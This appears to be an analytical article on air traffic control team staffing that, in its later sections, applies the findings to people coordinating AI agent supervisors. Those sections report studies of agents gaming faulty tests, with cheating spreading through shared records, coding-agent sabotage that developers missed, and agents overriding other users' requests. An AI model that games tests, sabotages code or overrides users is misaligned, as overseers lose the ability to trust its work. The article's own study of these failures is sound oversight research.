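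Each tactical controller added to a planner's team saves fewer staff than the last, while the planner's work grows. Sharing each planner between two tactical controllers saves 6 of the 24 controllers, moving to three saves another 2, and moving to four saves 1 more. The total saving can never reach half, because every sector still has its own tactical controller. A centre that already uses one planner for two tactical controllers would therefore gain much less from a larger team than it did from the first step, and would take on more risk.

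The model also differs slightly from SESAR's account of what overloads the planner. With four tactical controllers and 40% of outer crossings under standing agreements, internal crossings take 700 seconds, helping the tactical controllers takes 1,200 and outer coordination takes 2,520. If collaborative control removed all the work on internal crossings and added nothing, the planner would still be busy 103% of the time. More standing agreements at the outer boundaries would help more. But if each internal level took 30 seconds instead of 10, internal crossings would take 2,100 seconds and SESAR's concern would look well founded. Timing planners at work could settle this.

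Better software shortens *t*. If each agreement took 20 seconds instead of 30, a planner with three tactical controllers would be busy 74% of the time instead of 93%, and a planner with four would be busy 99% of the time instead of 123%. With the same traffic and airspace, a centre with good tools might therefore assign three tactical controllers to each planner where another centre could assign only two.

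In extended terminal airspace, standing agreements often cover more of the traffic, which is why the SESAR Joint Undertaking thought larger teams more likely to work there. But most of that traffic is climbing or descending, and its tactical controllers may need more help. If standing agreements cover 70% of outer crossings but each of four tactical controllers needs ten minutes of help an hour instead of five, the planner's work would take 121% of the available time, almost as much as in the original case.

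### When two people need the planner at once

A planner's busy share is an average, but overload usually happens during peaks. If coordination rises by a quarter for 15 minutes, a planner supporting two tactical controllers goes from 62% to 74% busy, which is uncomfortable but manageable. A planner supporting three goes from 93% to 109%, and some offers will still be waiting when the peak ends.

Queues also form before the planner reaches 100%. Suppose each task takes 30 seconds on average and the planner handles tasks in the order they arrive. The waiting formula for telephone calls in the London simulation then gives an average wait of about 50 seconds for a planner with two tactical controllers and just over six minutes with three. Adding the third controller increases the workload by half and makes the wait more than seven times as long.

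In practice, planners put urgent requests first instead of working through tasks in strict order. They can usually leave an offer for a flight that is ten minutes away while they help a tactical controller with two converging aircraft. This lets a planner stay useful even when busy for a fairly large share of the time, but it doesn't help when two urgent requests arrive together.

Suppose each tactical controller needs the planner's immediate help for six minutes in every hour, and that these minutes fall at random. Two tactical controllers would then need the planner at the same time for about 36 seconds an hour. With three, at least two would need the planner at the same time for 1.7 minutes an hour, and with four, for 3.1 minutes. Going from two tactical controllers to four increases this overlap about fivefold, because four controllers form six possible pairs instead of one.

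The difficult minutes won't fall at random, because a storm, a closed runway or a wave of arrivals can make every sector in the group difficult at once. In the worst case, all the tactical controllers have the same difficult six minutes, and the planner has to choose which of them to help. By then, the planner has probably dropped the less urgent work, as the assistants in the FAA's 2005 experiment did in heavy traffic. This helps the team cope for a while, but the unanswered offers later become problems for the tactical controllers.

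A useful test of a larger team would therefore measure how long tactical controllers waited for the planner and how often two of them needed help at once. A test with four tactical controllers also needs at least one scenario in which all four sectors fill up at the same time, because that would show whether four is too many for one planner.

### Where centres use the team

So far, centres have introduced only the team with one planner and two tactical controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden as users. It says that a number of sectors can work this way at reasonably high traffic, but doesn't expect the team to suit every sector at every traffic level.

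The list is undated, so it can't show whether all six countries were still using the team in 2025 or 2026, or whether others had started. It also doesn't include the times of day when each centre uses the team, and a centre that shares a planner between one pair of sectors for an hour each evening counts the same as one that does so all day in half its airspace.

Official plans don't go beyond two tactical controllers per planner either. One deployment action in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Increased automation support* is for service providers to set up sector teams that include one planner with two tactical controllers, in en route or extended terminal airspace and only "in specific airspace configurations".

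The eATM Portal's *Multi-Sector Planning En-route* says that lower workload might bring "marginal capacity gains", and that aircraft might fly slightly more direct routes because one planner looks after adjacent sectors. It gives the end of 2024 as a guide date for full operation, but sets no mandatory deadline. The objective leaves out 11 EU states, including France, whose service provider helped to run the SESAR project.

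Such caution makes sense because the team saves staff only in hours of moderate traffic, and only some centres will have enough of those hours to cover the cost of new software, procedures, training and a safety assessment. The best evidence would be a year of staffing records from one of the six countries, showing how many hours the team was open, how much traffic it handled and how often a supervisor had to call in a second planner.

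### One controller and no planner

Removing a sector's planner saves more staff than sharing one planner between sectors. Centres already do this at quiet times, when one person can do both jobs. The London researchers also tried some runs with single controllers in 2012, but these were not part of their 17 matched comparisons, so they don't show how much of a team's traffic one person could take over.

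A more ambitious version would keep one controller per sector even when traffic is heavy. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes a simulation of this "single-controller operation" in Braunschweig in autumn 2023. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked an unfamiliar high-altitude sector over north-west Germany. They worked in teams of two and alone, in an order that varied between pairs, with traffic at 40% and 80% of the sector's permitted maximum.

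The single controller had six extra tools. One highlighted aircraft that needed attention, another suggested conflict-free routes, and a third automatically accepted conflict-free offers from neighbouring sectors. The other three listed flights in order of when they would leave the sector, shaded the map, and gave information through sound. Every aircraft could also receive basic instructions by data link. The teams of two had none of the extra tools and spoke to pilots by radio.

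| | Team of two, 40% traffic | One controller, 40% | Team of two, 80% traffic | One controller, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong exit levels per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Share of time spent speaking to pilots | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

At 80% traffic, the controllers working alone did about as well as the teams. During the runs, they rated their workload no differently than the teams did on the five-point ISA scale, and the average across all conditions was 2.39, between "relaxed" and "comfortable". They answered the workload prompt faster when alone, in 6.6 seconds instead of 8.3. They may have had more time to spare, but the researchers point out that the teams may have been slower because the two controllers were talking to each other.

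The results of the questionnaires after each run were less favourable. *Lesson Learned* (Hunger, Christoffels and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly higher workload for controllers working alone. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can cope minute by minute and still feel afterwards that the hour was hard. But a centre would want to know which result predicts how controllers feel after a full shift.

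The absence of any loss of separation in the 14 single-controller runs is encouraging but proves little about safety. Those runs covered only 11 hours of traffic, so the true rate could still be as high as one loss every three or four hours, which no centre could accept. The two-person teams had seven losses in 11 runs, far more than real controllers would have, partly because the staff who played pilots and neighbouring controllers made deliberate mistakes and didn't correct the participants' errors.

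Wrong exit levels are perhaps the most interesting result, because getting them right is the planner's main job. In light traffic, the single controllers had slightly more of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers sensibly suggest that a planner would have caught some of these errors, which the software did not highlight. In heavy traffic, the single controllers had slightly fewer.

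### What replaced the planner?

Data link replaced much of the single controller's radio communication with pilots. In heavy traffic, the single controller spoke to pilots for less than one of the 47 minutes analysed, compared with about ten for the tactical controller in a team of two. The single controller also had far fewer pilots' replies to listen to. The researchers call data link the main enabler of the concept.

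Data link would have given a team of two the same relief. As in London, only the new team had the new tools, so the simulation can't separate the effect of removing the planner from the effect of better equipment. It does show that one person with the new tools can match two people with older equipment at these traffic levels, which is useful to a centre that is short of staff and already plans to buy the tools.

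The assumption about data link is also optimistic. The researchers had pilots answer about as quickly as they would by voice, although they put the usual response time for data link today at two minutes. With a two-minute wait, a controller has to remember which instructions are still unanswered and use the radio for anything urgent. Controllers would also have to speak to any aircraft without working data link, which would add back some of the speaking time.

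The simulation also made planning easy. Coordination with neighbouring sectors went through an electronic tool with a limited set of options, so the planning job that the single controller took over was smaller than in a real centre. The researchers had not yet studied wind, weather, military flights or a failure of the support tools. Of these, a tool failure matters most to a controller working alone, because nobody else is there to notice a mistake. The article cites the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, where investigators found that the high workload of a controller working alone was one of the causes.

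### Where the 40% saving comes from

The estimate that single-controller operation could raise cost efficiency by 40% was calculated from the traffic level, not measured. If a team of two can handle 60 aircraft an hour, one controller working alone at 80% of that level handles 48, which is 60% more than the team's 30 per controller. Handling all 60 would take 1.25 single controllers instead of two, or 37.5% fewer controller-hours, which is close to the published 40%.

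*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* calls this "purely theoretical", since no sector can have 1.25 controllers. A centre could use one controller up to 80% and add a second above that. The saving would then depend on how many hours a day the sector stays below 80%. Or the centre could divide four sectors into five smaller ones and use five controllers instead of eight. But smaller sectors mean more boundaries and more agreements, so each controller might no longer be able to manage 48 aircraft.

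Some of the saving may not need new technology. The article cites Tien and Hoffman (2009), who assumed that a second controller adds 60% to what one can handle. On that assumption, one person without extra tools could manage 62.5% of a team's traffic, or 37.5 aircraft an hour in the example. That is 25% more per person than in a team of two. The tools and data link would account for the increase from 37.5 to 48 aircraft an hour. The 40% estimate leaves out their cost and the option of combining sectors, which centres already use to save staff.

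In theory, single-controller operation at 80% needs as many controllers for the same traffic as one planner with four tactical controllers, or 15 for the 12 sectors in the earlier table. The researchers rate the potential of single-controller operation to relieve staff shortages as high and that of the multi-sector planner as only medium, but single-controller operation is their own concept. The two concepts also have different weaknesses, since a planner with four tactical controllers may be unable to help two of them at once and a single controller has no planner to ask.

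The Braunschweig team also has not tested several single-controller sectors side by side, which it recommends as a next step. Its research staff played the neighbouring controllers and had no aircraft of their own to separate. If every sector in a centre had one controller, both controllers in each negotiation would also be talking to their own aircraft.

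## What the results suggest for one person coordinating several AI agent supervisors

In single-controller operation, software takes over much of the planner's job and a person keeps the tactical job. Companies that use AI agents may divide the work the opposite way, with software carrying out the tasks and a person planning and coordinating them. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little direction, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. An agent supervisor, which may be another agent or a person, can oversee a group of agents, and one person may coordinate several supervisors.

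A person coordinating several AI agent supervisors is in a similar position to a planner supporting several tactical controllers. But none of the air traffic studies involved AI agents, so any conclusions drawn from them about this arrangement are inferences. Experiments with agents in 2026 support some of these inferences and weaken others.

### Planner and coordinator, part by part

| Team with a shared planner | Groups of AI agents |
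|---|---|
| Shared planner | Human coordinator |
| Tactical controller | Agent supervisor |
| Sector | A group's area of work, such as one part of a program |
| Flight | Task |
| Crossing an internal boundary | Handover of a task from one group to another |
| Agreed level | What the first group must deliver, and in what form |
| Standing agreement | A fixed rule for accepting routine work |

Suppose a shop has one group of agents for its payment system and another for its website. To add discount codes, the payment group writes the price calculation, and the website group then adds a box for customers to enter the code. The coordinator decides in advance what the payment group will deliver, as a planner shared by two sectors chooses the altitude at which an aircraft will cross between them. If the payment group later changes what it delivers, the website group's plans may no longer work,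 so the coordinator needs to know about the change.

### What may carry over

A coordinator's workload probably depends on both the number of tasks and how many of them the groups share. This is an inference from the arithmetic of shared flights, where each shared flight left the planner one fewer flight to follow but added an internal level to choose. Handovers could also take more work than in air traffic control, because a programming task often goes back for corrections, while a flight normally crosses an internal boundary once. If two groups shared 10 tasks and half of them went back once and then crossed again, there would be 20 handovers instead of 10.

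The results also suggest that a coordinator needs software to filter out routine handovers, as the London planners did. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool with 16 developers. It showed which jobs depended on each other and which agents needed attention. Each developer ran several coding agents at once on sets of six small jobs, both with and without the tool.

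| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed jobs 63% faster with the tool, but the differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The tool showed them which agents had finished, stalled or asked for input, but they had to read a busy agent's work to find out whether it was taking the wrong approach. The tool also combined a planning screen, a log and a live dashboard, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

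A coordinator who sees only summaries would probably lose awareness of the work, as SESAR's planners did when software accepted offers for them. This is also an inference, but some of the developers described the same effect. Two said that when they worked without the tool, checking each agent in turn reminded them what it was doing. Another described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation."

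People may not notice that they have lost awareness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A coordinator's confidence may therefore be as unreliable as a controller's own rating of situational awareness.

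Explicit warnings don't fully solve this. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with warnings on the screen, 56% accepted malicious code.

### Work that passes the test but is wrong

Standing agreements work well partly because everyone can see whether a flight has kept to them. For example, the radar display shows whether a flight due at flight level 260 is at that level. A coordinator would often have to rely on a test instead, and code can pass a test without working as intended.

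Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents exploit a faulty test. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

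When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after they saw a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

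The results suggest that a coordinator's rule for accepting routine work could spread a fault from one group of agents to the next if the groups can see each other's accepted results. Air traffic control has no close equivalent, because a flight that crosses at the wrong level doesn't make later flights more likely to do the same. Keeping separate records might limit the spread. When new agents took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen an empty record.

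The percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid chose problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments. No people took part, so the experiments can't show whether a human coordinator would have noticed the cheating in time to stop it.

### Dozens of agents under one researcher

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

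Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic then moved them to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so many agents could work at once without editing the same file.

This is like a group of air traffic sectors where standing agreements cover almost every crossing. Each agent had an exact statement to prove, and the computer check settled whether it had succeeded. That may be why one person could direct so many agents, though this is an inference. Directing dozens of agents would be much harder if a person had to judge their work, as with the design of the shop's website.

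In a later experiment, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. The lead agent acted as an agent supervisor with no human coordinator above it.

### One supervisor for three aircraft

NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, ran a simulation to test whether one person on the ground could supervise three autonomous aircraft. NASA is studying remote supervision partly because cargo demand is rising and the supply of pilots is limited, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

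The simulated aircraft flew fixed routes between two San Francisco Bay Area airports about 65 kilometres apart. Wisk's supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures and also handled ordinary traffic. The scenarios included missed approaches and diversions to another airport. Brinkmann writes in *Aerospace America* that the simulations lasted four days and that a supervisor sometimes had more than one emergency at once.

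Wisk (2026) announced in July that the simulation supported the feasibility of one supervisor for three aircraft. The researchers measured response times, situational awareness and workload, including on the Bedford scale, but the announcement includes no scores. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time. Without these figures, it is hard to know how much spare capacity the supervisors had. The ratio is at least consistent with a January 2026 NASA finding, which Brinkmann also reports, that monitoring more than four aircraft at a time could overwhelm one person.

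Wisk's three aircraft and the average peak of 3.25 coding agents in the experiment by Long and colleagues are close to SESAR's suggestion of three or four tactical controllers per planner. The similarity means little, because SESAR counted controllers, who each direct many aircraft, while the two newer figures count individual aircraft or agents. In both newer studies, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervised the aircraft or agents directly, without a layer of supervisors in between, so these studies can't show how many such supervisors one person could coordinate.

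### Controllers can step in

Tactical controllers who share a planner are licensed for their sectors and know much of the planner's job, so if the planner falls behind, one of them can handle an urgent crossing directly.

Human supervisors could give a coordinator similar help. An agent could presumably take over some of the work too, but it couldn't make any decisions the company wants a person to make, even when that person is busy, so the team would have less help when it most needed it.

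A tactical controller can also tell the planner that a plan won't work, or call the operations supervisor if the team is overloaded. Whether an AI agent reports problems in this way depends on the model. In the cheating experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid notes that in other researchers' work, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

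Warnings between agents worked best if they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had. A tactical controller who hears a colleague object to an unsafe clearance would be unlikely to issue it just because the computer had accepted a similar one earlier.

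Agents may also be worse than controllers at settling handovers among themselves. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents in four simulated settings where users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

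Those agents worked for different simulated users, whereas supervisors under one coordinator would share a goal, so their handovers might go better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but have more trouble when they must treat each other as equals. This suggests that a coordinator's agent supervisors might manage routine handovers well but need help with the unusual ones that two tactical controllers would settle in a short conversation.

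### The same mistake in every group

Two tactical controllers with similar training can make the same mistake, but because they are different people, one often notices what the other has missed. Agent supervisors may all run on the same model, and even different models tend to make the same errors. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

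Suppose each of four agent supervisors has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of fault. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it once in 10,000 cases. If they all had the same weakness, all four could miss it once in 10 cases. Either way, when all four missed the fault, the coordinator would see them agree.

This differs from the overload a planner faces when too many tactical controllers ask for help at once. Supervisors that share a weakness might not ask for help at all, so every group could make the same mistake while the coordinator's workload stayed low.

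### Speed and capacity

Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word). Adults read about 5.3 tokens a second. In ten minutes, an agent that writes 40 tokens a second produces about 18,000 words, which would take a person an hour and a quarter to read. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September produced about 6 billion tokens in 11 days, which on average is more than a thousand times faster than a person reads.

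A coordinator doesn't have to read everything, just as a planner doesn't listen to every radio call. Agents' speed matters more at handovers. A planner usually has some minutes to consider a flight before it reaches the boundary, but a group of agents could receive faulty work and build a good deal on it before the coordinator saw it. Unlike aircraft, agents can usually stop and wait, so a coordinator who falls behind could pause a group and accept some delay, unless its agents were operating something that had to keep running.

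Control centres also know roughly how much traffic a sector can take, and NASA's researchers could test whether new tools justified a higher limit. Groups of agents have no such tested limit, and the number of agents would be a poor measure, because 999 helpers with exact statements to prove may need less attention than three with vague instructions. The clearest limit Martin reports is hardware. More than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Companies also replace their models far more often than airlines replace their aircraft, so any limit that researchers did measure might soon be out of date.

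A company would still have a stronger reason than a control centre to give each coordinator more groups. In the earlier example with 12 sectors, moving from two tactical controllers per planner to four reduced the staff only from 18 to 15, because every sector kept its own tactical controller. If the agent supervisors are software, the same change for 12 groups of agents would cut the staff from six people to three.
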